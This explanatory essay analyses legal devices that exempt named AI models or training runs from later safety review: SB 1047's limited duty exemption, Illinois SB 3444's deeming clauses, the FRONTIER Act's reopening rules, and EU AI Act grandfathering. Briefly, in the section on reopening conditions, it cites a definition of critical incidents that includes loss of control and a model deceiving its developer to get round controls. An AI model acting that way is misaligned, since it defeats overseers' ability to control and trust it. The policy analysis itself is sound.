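# Exempting named AI systems from later safety review

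## What does it mean to pre-clear a named AI system?

To pre-clear an AI system is to decide in advance that a named system or training run counts as having met a review requirement that would otherwise apply to it later. A legislature could write this decision into a statute, or an agency could make it under its statutory powers. Either way, the developer does not have to put the named system through the later review.

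Pre-clearing a named system matters in practice because lawmakers have begun to require reviews of the most capable AI models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's overview of these rules. Several bills in Congress would go further, though none has become law. Developers will have models on the market before many of these duties start, often ones that have already been tested, and they have an interest in making those tests count.

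### Models, training runs and systems

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer chooses a design, supplies data, and then does a training run, in which a procedure automatically and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts an existing model to a task or changes how it behaves.

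The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill for federal oversight of frontier AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards that total, so a model can become a frontier model after its original training run has ended.

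Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission's help desk for the act says that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with some independence, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have an interface. The same model can therefore be used in both a plain chat window and an agent that runs commands on a computer, and a reviewer who tests only the chat window learns rather little about the agent.

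"Review" can also mean different things. In a safety evaluation, testers set the model tasks to find out what it can do, such as help with a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold. Reviews set out in legislation often cover more than that, or something else. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside body would assess the developer's risk framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations, and judge whether these are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. So saying that a model passed its review can mean that someone tested the model itself or that someone found the company's procedures adequate.

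### The Model A clause

Suppose a statute whose section 10 requires an independent safety review of every large AI model. The legislature then adds one invented sentence:

> Model A, version 3, reviewed in March, shall be deemed to meet section 10.

Deemed compliance is a legal rule that treats a requirement as met without anyone checking whether it was. For example, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol "shall be deemed to have complied" with certain conditions once it signs a specified kind of testing agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models, but the models do not have to do well in the tests.

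The Model A clause is less generous than that, because Model A was already reviewed in March. If that review covered everything section 10 requires, the clause only avoids a duplicate review and some paperwork. If section 10 requires more, the clause exempts Model A from the additional requirements, and nobody will know how it would have done on them.

As written, the sentence leaves four matters open.

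1. What it names. "Model A, version 3" could mean one fixed set of weights, or the product that the company sells under that label, with whatever tools and filters it adds next year. Companies choose their own version numbers, so a loose name hands the developer some control over the scope of its own exemption.
2. Which duties count as met. Section 10 may contain several, and "section 10" covers all of them.
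3. How long it lasts. With no end date, the exemption runs until the legislature repeals it.
4. What reopens the question. A reopening condition is an event, such as an incident or a new capability finding, that ends the exemption or allows a new review. The clause has none.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" could serve as a condition for reopening a clearance. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, loss of control of the model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The Illinois bill leaves more to the developer, which has to describe its own process for deciding when a model presents "material new risks" and needs further assessment.

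A power to stop a dangerous model does not replace a reopening condition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If Model A came under such an order and the order then lapsed, the invented clause would still deem the model to meet section 10.

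With the gaps filled, the sentence might read:

> Until 31 December 2028, the weights that the March report identifies as Model A, version 3, are deemed to meet section 10(a) as in force on 1 March, unless the developer reports a critical safety incident involving them.

That grants much less. Most of the argument over pre-clearance is about which of these two sentences a legislature would pass.

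### Four duties the clause might switch off

A requirement to review AI models can take at least four forms. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, but it is a useful example because it includes some version of each.

Review before release is the most familiar kind. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments done under its own framework. Strictly, this is a duty to disclose, and no official has to approve anything. Pre-clearing Model A from such a duty helps only if Model A is still unreleased, because the duty no longer applies once the model is on sale.

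The same bill would require the report again when a developer deploys a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or adding a new feature. A clause that names version 3 removes this duty only if the altered model still counts as version 3, which is hard to decide.

Periodic reviews recur whether or not anything has changed. Large developers would need an outside compliance audit every year, and the largest would need an assessment report at least every six months. These reviews examine the developer's framework and practices across all its models, so exempting Model A would mean excluding one model from a review of the whole company. That is awkward when the same security team and controls serve every model.

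The findings of a safety review can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same. Users discover better ways to prompt the model and attach better tools to it. What the legal definition covers can also change. One part of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk concerns help with weapons that is "not publicly available". A model's answer could meet that definition in March but not two years later, because the same material has appeared elsewhere. An unchanged model can therefore come to look safer or more dangerous over time, and a periodic review would detect either change.

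Review under a rule adopted later is the hardest case. For the other duties, a legislature can compare the March report with the text of the requirement and see what it is excusing, but a future rule has no text yet. Suppose the March reviewers tested whether Model A could help someone build a biological weapon, and in November the agency adds a requirement to test whether models can evade their developer's control. The March report contains nothing on that point because nobody had asked for it. Model A must take the new test if the clause refers to section 10 as it stood on 1 March, but is exempt if the clause refers to section 10 as amended from time to time.

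Later rules are a real possibility. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks at least once a year and update them as needed. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an outside reviewer's licence after finding that changes in technology had made the reviewer's methods obsolete. An open-ended pre-clearance could then leave in force a result from a method that the regulator no longer accepts.

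Developers have the most to gain in this case, since they cannot budget for a duty that does not exist yet. They can also fairly argue that a new rule is not always wiser, because some amendments only change a form. Laws such as New York's, which have passed but take effect later, belong with the easier cases because their text is already available to compare.

### Grandfathering, category exemptions, safe harbours and waivers

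Several other legal devices spare AI developers a duty, and people often run them together with pre-clearance.

Grandfathering exempts everything that existed before a set date from a new rule, whether or not anyone ever reviewed it. For example, the EU's AI Act does not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). This exemption is temporary and does not cover the practices that the act prohibits.

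A category exemption depends on the kind of model or how it is used. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints beside *Recital 100*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Any laboratory's prototype qualifies until the laboratory puts it on the market.

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability or penalties. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that published and followed a safety protocol, and published a transparency report, would not be liable for "critical harms" (100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage) unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This rewards the developer for doing safety work, whereas pre-clearance excuses it from some of that work and does not by itself change who is liable if something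 goes wrong.

Pre-clearance most resembles a waiver, which is an agency's decision not to apply a rule to a particular applicant, usually for a limited time. The FRONTIER Act includes something similar on a small scale. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to a different schedule with a particular company. Waivers and pre-clearances can both benefit a single named party. But an agency that grants a waiver accepts that the applicant has not met the rule, whereas a pre-clearance treats the rule as met, so the public record shows a compliant system.

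### The other meaning of "preclearance"

In American debate, "preclearance" usually means nearly the opposite, a duty to get the government's permission before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to advanced models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats section 3(c) as the end of that idea.

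The wording is a little narrower, limiting what officials may create under section 3 of the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a separate provision preserves any authority agencies already have by statute.

Critics doubt that the disclaimer describes what happens in practice, and argue that developers do in effect need the government's permission. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls the scheme a de facto preclearance requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime" and points to the government's decision to revoke public access to Fable, a model developed by Anthropic. The Center for American Progress describes an emerging licensing system that is voluntary in name only, and also cites the export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's models in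 June.

Pre-clearance in the sense of the Model A clause removes a duty, so section 3(c) does not forbid it, but the order does not grant it either. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose model went through the federal tests could not rely on the order to claim exemption from a later requirement. Any credit for completing the tests would come from customers. In *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (TechTarget, 2026), Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, said that a completed federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the detailed framework offers anything firmer, because the administration had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

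### Clearing a training run

The Model A clause covers a finished model that reviewers have at least had access to. A legislature could also pre-clear a future training run, with a clause such as "the training run that Developer B starts in June shall be deemed to meet section 10." If the legislature votes in March, nobody can test the resulting model because it does not yet exist.

Officials could still examine the planned amount of computing, the data, the security of the site where the weights will be stored, and the developer's procedures for halting the run if something looks wrong. The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold is also an amount of computing, so officials can infer from the planned amount that the model will be a frontier model, but not whether it will be able to carry out a cyberattack unaided. Before the run begins, Developer B could fill in the intended use, the planned languages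 and a contact address in the bill's release report, but not the results of the risk assessments.

A clearance of this kind therefore rests on a forecast. The Illinois bill makes limited use of one in its liability shield, whose publication conditions do not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the model and one that it has already evaluated in a similar way. The developer makes this forecast, and no agency has to agree with it. The forecast may be good for a modest successor to a well-tested model. It is least reliable for a training run meant to produce something new, which is also where a review has the most to find.

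Naming a training run also identifies a system less precisely than giving a version number. Developers save copies of the weights during training and fine-tune the final copy into several products, which can count as new models under Recital 97 of the AI Act. The clause for Developer B does not specify which of these copies and products are exempt. A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by clearing the run only for requirements about the run, such as site security or the training plan, and reviewing the model once it exists.

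## Which American laws and bills let an earlier review count for a later one?

California came close to a rule of this kind in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have placed safety duties on developers of "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Under the text of 5 June 2024, a developer could free a particular model from most of those duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". An Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no developer relied on it. The bill's drafters still had to settle most of the questions that the Model A clause leaves open. Two bills from 2026, one in Illinois and one in Congress, handle the same problems very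 differently.

### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

Under SB 1047, a model qualified if its developer could give "reasonable assurance" that it had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage, damage on the same scale from crimes the model commits on its own, or a harm of comparable severity.

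"Reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean full or practical certainty. An earlier wording had required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which sounds more demanding. But the developer also had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". The bill put no number on the margin. It was stricter about modifications, which included further training, access to tools, removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A developer could not qualify by showing that the model behaved well as shipped, because a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

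The definition also treated a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Exempt models were therefore part of the baseline for judging new ones. If an exempt model already gave a certain amount of help with a cyberattack, a new model that gave the same help added nothing to that baseline and could be exempt too.

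A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. It could claim it before training if the planned model would have no more general capability than an existing model that either had an exemption itself or was a smaller model, outside the bill, that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it could test the finished model under the developer's own safety protocol and claim the exemption based on the results, but it had to observe the full set of precautions until then.

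Almost no developer could have used the first route at first. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the committee's hearing on 18 June. The developer of the first covered model would normally expect it to be more capable than those models, and so could not claim otherwise in advance. That developer would have had to train under full precautions and then test. Once its model had an exemption, every developer planning a weaker model could have cited that exemption and skipped both the precautions and the tests. The bill did not explain what would happen to those later models if the first exemption turned out to be wrong.

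Under the bill, no official had to approve an exemption. The developer had to certify the basis for its claim, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. If it used the second route, it also had to supply its test methods and results. The Division would have issued guidance on who qualified and advised the Attorney General about violations, but it could not have refused an exemption.

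The exemption meant the developer no longer had to protect the weights against theft to the bill's standard, keep the ability to shut the model down, write and follow a safety protocol, certify its compliance every year, or put safeguards in place before commercial release. Under the June text, it still had to report safety incidents, so the committee's analysis is not quite right to describe exempt models as free of all the bill's downstream requirements. These incidents included unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, but not theft of an exempt model's weights. Since an exempt model was not supposed to have a hazardous capability, a report of such use would have been good evidence that the exemption was a mistake.

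### Mistaken exemptions and altered copies

SB 1047 treated honest and careless mistakes differently. A developer that made a good-faith error before training was "deemed to be in compliance" if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. But a model exempted before training did not have to undergo the capability tests that the bill required of other models after training, so a developer could miss the 30-day window simply because it had no obligation to look for the error.

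If a developer wrongly declared a model exempt because it had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing, the exemption gave no protection and the developer's duties had applied all along. A first violation could cost up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, which would be up to $10 million for a model at the bottom of the covered range. This exemption is weaker than the Model A clause because the legislature would have let developers declare their own models exempt but held them responsible if they had no good grounds for doing so.

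Under SB 1047, a risk or weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the time the model was released. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in November a testing group finds a way to prompt it into giving useful help with an attack on a power grid. The discovery does not make the March determination unreasonable, because nobody knew of the method in March. It is less clear whether the exemption survives. The bill's definition applied the exemption if a developer "can provide" reasonable assurance, in the present tense, and by November this developer no longer can. The bill had no clause covering this situation and set no end date for the exemption.

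The bill defined a "derivative model" as a copy of another model, changed or unchanged, or a combination of a model with other software. A derivative could not receive an exemption, and most of the bill's duties did not apply to it. The developer of the original had to take account of what derivatives could do. If someone fine-tuned a copy with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, the copy no longer counted as a derivative, and whoever fine-tuned it was responsible for it as a new model. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

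The privacy committee considered a proposal to replace the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and compared the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI's guidance to customers suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is about 65 million times the second. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the comparison suggests that a model can change in ways that matter long before it reaches a threshold of this sort. Under the exemption, the safety of fine-tuning that changed a model's behaviour but stayed below the threshold depended on the original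 developer's safety margin.

The committee also found a loophole. The definition did not require a derivative to belong to someone else, so a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered to different hardware, and treat the copy as an exempt derivative. The amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

### Why the committee removed the exemption

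The privacy committee gave two reasons for removing the exemption. It found it confusing to ask developers to judge a model before the model exists, and it quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that a developer must train a model to test it, but may not train it until the developer has decided whether the exemption applies.

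The June text does not support this. It let a developer that could not decide in advance train the model under the ordinary precautions and test it afterwards. The exemption before training did not require tests of the new model, because it rested on a comparison with an existing one. That comparison could be wrong, since developers do not always predict correctly what a larger training run will produce. The committee removed both exemptions, although this risk is an argument against only the one before training.

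The committee also objected on principle. SB 1047 assumed that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so "it makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". But in the same analysis, the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that within five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously. It preferred to let the Frontier Model Division change the size threshold by regulation from 2027. This would have released harmless models as a class, but later than the exemption, which released them one at a time.

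A supporter of the bill could reasonably regret the removal of the exemption, on the view that it did not improve safety. Size is a crude sign of danger, and the first models over the size threshold might well have had no hazardous capability. With the exemption, their developers would have tested them, found nothing and carried on as usual, while companies behind the frontier would have had hardly any paperwork. Without it, every covered model needed a governance programme and a yearly certification, and from 2028 a certificate from an outside auditor. A developer could still argue in its risk assessment that the model was too weak to do serious harm, so the result for a harmless model would usually be the same at a higher cost.

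If capability tests reliably find what a model can do, an exemption based on them adds little risk, and the case for keeping the second route is strong. If the tests often miss things, some of the exempt models would have been dangerous, and the shutdown capability and protected weights would have mattered for those models. The first route is harder to defend in either case, because it required no tests of the exempted model.

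### Illinois SB 3444

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Act in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, gives more credit for earlier work and requires less in return. It is the liability shield described earlier, and it does not separately require developers to publish a safety protocol or a transparency report, so a developer that publishes neither loses the shield but breaks no rule. A developer that the bill excuses from these steps therefore gets legal protection without doing the work otherwise required for it.

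The clause closest to pre-clearance drops both publication conditions when the developer does not reasonably "foresee" a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. One of those conditions is that the developer followed its protocol before release, so a developer that uses the clause need not have followed any protocol for the new model. The earlier evaluation also does not have to be public, so a developer could satisfy the clause without publishing a document about either model.

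The clause is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the developer must compare the new model with one it evaluated, not one that only benefited from the clause. A developer that releases five successive versions and evaluates only the first must compare the fifth with the first. Small differences between versions therefore cannot add up unnoticed, at least if the developer applies the clause honestly. SB 1047 let a developer base one exemption on another, but only if the new model was no more capable than the earlier one.

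The weak point is the word "foresee", because the shield depends on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, even after a disaster has shown that the model's risks differed from its predecessor's. A court could find the developer's forecast unreasonable, but only after the harm had happened and without the published assessments that would help it decide. The clause does not require the developer to write its forecast down.

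Three other provisions treat a developer as compliant because of its dealings with another party. A developer can use the first two if it has produced a protocol similar to the one the act describes.

The European route requires the developer to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The bill does not make the shield depend on whether the developer then follows the code.

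Under the federal route, the testing agreement must provide access to the developer's models, facilitate evaluations of matters such as cyber and biological risk, and allow the government to release information about evaluations of models already on the market. The developer must also certify to the state's Attorney General that such an agreement exists, and a materially false statement in the certification would violate the act.

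The broadest route deems a developer to comply with the whole act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The developer must actually comply, which is better than only promising to, but the bill doesn't say who decides which frameworks are similar enough. If a court accepted California's law on published safety frameworks as similar, the largest companies could qualify in Illinois without doing anything new.

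None of the three provisions names a model. They give the credit to the developer, so it extends to models the developer has not yet designed. A legislature that passed the Model A clause, by contrast, would know which system it was exempting. Under SB 3444, a company could sign a federal agreement in 2026 and still be deemed compliant for a model trained in 2029. The bill ends that status only if the federal government adopts overlapping requirements for frontier developers, in which case the entire act, including the shield, would cease to apply.

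The drafting is also ambiguous. The European and federal routes deem the developer to have complied with "subsection (a)", which contains the rule about intentional and reckless harm as well as the publication conditions. A court would probably apply the deeming only to the publication conditions, since it would be strange to treat a reckless company as careful because it had signed a testing agreement, but the text could be read to cover both.

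State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026 and is the only sponsor listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It went to the Executive Committee on 17 February and on to AI and Social Media the next day. The Senate set a committee deadline of 27 March and later moved it to 24 April, and the record up to that point shows no vote. Illinois has adopted independent audits, which take a very different approach from the bill.

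Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an overstatement, since the bill does not protect intentional or reckless conduct and does not cover smaller harms. It is a fairer description of the deeming provisions, under which a signature can replace the published evidence that was supposed to justify the protection.

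### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose definitions appeared earlier, contains no provision that counts an earlier review of a model, or an agreement with an agency, as compliance with a later duty. Its only safe harbour for developers is a minor rule that excuses inaccurate statements in a release report if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

The bill would give independent verification organisations, the licensed outside bodies that would assess the largest developers, immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. An injured party could overcome that immunity only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. A developer whose model passed would have no equivalent protection. A verification organisation would still need to be careful to keep its licence,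 which the Under Secretary must revoke if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

Earlier findings carry over under this bill because an assessment stands until the next one, up to six months later. But if new information, emergent capabilities or material changes to a model lead the reviewer to conclude that an earlier favourable finding is "no longer valid", the reviewer must report this to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the reviewer has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

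This is the most complete reopening mechanism in any of the three bills, and one could attach it to a pre-clearance with little change. However, it applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also starts with a judgement by the reviewer, so a reviewer that does little monitoring between reports will find little to withdraw.

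The annual audit of large developers allows even less use of earlier results. A clean report one year does not shorten the next year's audit. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own risk framework and examines its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward.

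The bill's drafting is least settled on changes to a model. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Besides the examples given earlier, the bill lists a new fine-tuning capability. The definition is nearly circular, since the main reason to ask whether a modification is substantial is to find out whether the developer must report on the model's risks again. The developer would describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue criteria.

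The definition is also about deployment, so it may not cover further training if the developer serves the retrained model through the same product with the same features. One could call the result a new model, which needs a report in any case. Confusingly, the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that they are substantial modifications too. A pre-clearance that ended on "substantial modification" in the deployment sense could miss further training, the most important kind of change.

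The emergency orders show that the drafters could be precise about altered models. Unless it says otherwise, an order against a model also covers versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging its weights, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. That breadth suits a restriction, but a clearance that broad would exempt models that nobody had examined.

Developers could be released from the duties for an existing model only if the Under Secretary raised the computing threshold. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and could raise it but not lower it. A model below the new threshold would stop being a frontier model, whatever its earlier reviews had found. The California committee preferred the same solution, releasing models by class.

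The bill would also avoid duplicate reviews more bluntly, by barring states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers in this area. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (reported in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A company that answers to only one authority has less need for a rule that lets a Californian review count in Illinois, but it would still face repeated reviews by that authority.

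Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the bill could become part of a combined one eligible for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

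### Voluntary federal testing

A good result in the voluntary tests under the June 2026 executive order gives a developer no legal protection by itself. Under the federal route in Illinois's SB 3444, however, a testing arrangement with no federal legal effect could have shielded a developer from liability, provided that the arrangement met the bill's conditions on access and publication. The state would have been relying on a federal programme whose content it did not control. The obvious partner for such an agreement is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. Congress has not formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. The executive branch could therefore reorganise it or change its tests without asking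 Congress, and the Illinois bill has no clause on what would then happen to a developer's deemed compliance.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released two days after the order, would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. FedScoop reports that the centre would evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, and that its guidelines and standards would be voluntary. The draft would give other laws a more dependable set of tests to recognise, but would not attach any legal consequence to passing them.

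The table sets the provisions side by side.

| Provision | Who decides | What is named | Which duties lapse | What reopens them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, exemption before training | The developer, by sworn certification | One planned model | Security, shutdown, safety protocol, capability tests, annual certification, release safeguards | An error the developer reports, or a risk it should have foreseen by release |
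| SB 1047, exemption after training | The developer, on its own test results | One trained model | The same, except the tests already done | A risk or testing weakness it should have foreseen by release |
| SB 3444, no material difference | The developer, by forecast | A new model, by comparison with one it has evaluated | Publishing and following a protocol, and publishing a report, as conditions of the liability shield | No stated event; a court could find the forecast unreasonable |
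| SB 3444, EU code or federal agreement | The developer, by agreeing | The developer, with all its models | The same conditions, if it has a similar protocol | No stated event, except overlapping federal rules |
| SB 3444, another state's framework | Not stated | The developer, with all its models | All requirements of the act | Failure to comply with the other state's framework, or overlapping federal rules |
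| FRONTIER Act | A licensed reviewer, for the largest developers | The developer's framework and practices | None | New information, emergent capabilities, material changes or an order from the Under Secretary |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal testers | Models that developers submit | None | Not applicable |

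## How do rules outside the United States treat AI systems already assessed or in use?

The exemptions in the American bills depend on a developer's test, forecast or agreement. The largest exemption in the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, depends on when a system reached the market. The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit checks and border control. A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, can avoid those duties if it did so before a cutoff date. This is grandfathering, because nobody has to have examined the system first. The act and an associated code of practice also give some credit for actual assessments, but much less.

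### What Article 111 spares existing systems

Article 111 contains the act's transitional rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended part of the article and postponed the start of the high-risk duties. The table follows the amended text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

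| Already on the market or in use | Before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | 2 August 2030 |
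| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic content (duty to mark it) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI components of the EU databases in Annex X | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

High-risk systems for private customers are the only group without a final deadline. Read literally, Article 111 exempts them from the whole act except Article 5's prohibitions. Their providers would then have no duty under the act to keep monitoring the systems' performance and risks after they go on sale, which the law firm Cobalt describes as a continuing obligation for high-risk systems. Only a change of design, which is usually the provider's decision, would bring an exempt system back under the act; a serious incident would not. Other EU law, including data protection and product safety law, still applies.

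The rule for Annex X comes closest to exempting systems by name. The annex identifies certain large EU databases by listing the legal acts that set them up, but it does not list the AI components inside them. Any component in place before 2 August 2027 qualifies without an earlier review, including some that nobody has built yet. However, later evaluations of each database must take the AI Act's requirements into account, and the components have to comply by the end of 2030. The Model A clause, by contrast, rests on an earlier review and has no end date.

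### A hiring system sold before and after the date

Suppose a company, Alder, makes a program that ranks job applicants and sells the first copy to a German retailer in November 2027, before the duties for recruitment systems begin on 2 December. In January 2028 a competitor, Birch, starts selling a program that works exactly the same way. Birch, but not Alder, has to meet requirements aimed at bias, inaccuracy, security weaknesses and lack of transparency, although both programs pose the same risks to applicants.

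The exemption includes the copies Alder sells in January as well as the retailer's. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, which explains how to read Article 111, the exemption applies to a system's "type and model" and depends on when the first unit went on the market or into service. Alder can therefore keep selling the program to new private customers in 2028 or 2035 without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same. If Alder intends the program for public authorities, it has until August 2030 to comply.

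One unit is enough for the exemption, provided it was lawfully on the market or in service. Under the act's definitions, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider's own use of a system counts as putting it into service. So Alder could arguably secure the exemption by using its system to rank its own job applicants in November 2027, before it had any customers.

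The word "unit" suits lifts and radios better than software. A customer who uses Alder's program over the internet never receives a copy, and Alder may retrain the model behind it every month. As Cobalt points out, the regulation does not clarify how large a design change must be to end the exemption. Many exemptions will end quickly if routine retraining is enough, but if it takes a redesign, a provider could keep an exempt product on sale for a very long time. The rule also gives Alder a reason to delay improvements, since a new design that reduced bias could trigger the full set of duties.

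### The sixteen-month postponement

The duties for recruitment systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Article 111 exempts systems that reach the market before the duties begin, so the postponement also gave companies more time to qualify for the exemption. Under the old timetable, a hiring system first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but now it may never have to.

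The way the legislators arranged the delay is open to a serious objection. They postponed the duties by sixteen months, but any private-sector system that enters the market in those months is exempt indefinitely if its design stays the same. Companies have known the new date since July 2026 and can time their launches to qualify for the exemption.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. According to Recital 2, this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Keeping the original date would have jeopardised the effective application of the rules and risked significantly higher costs, according to Recital 40.

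Those are good reasons to wait, because it makes little sense to demand proof of compliance before the standards and assessors are ready. But they do not explain why a system first sold during the delay should still be exempt once the standards exist. According to Recital 39, the grace period is meant to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems already on the market. A final deadline would have achieved both aims, and Article 111 sets one for every other group in the table.

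One could defend the open-ended exemption as protection for customers like the German retailer, who bought a system in good faith and would have to replace it if the provider chose not to bring it up to standard. That reason does not apply to someone who buys the same program from Alder in 2035.

### Changes that the provider planned in advance

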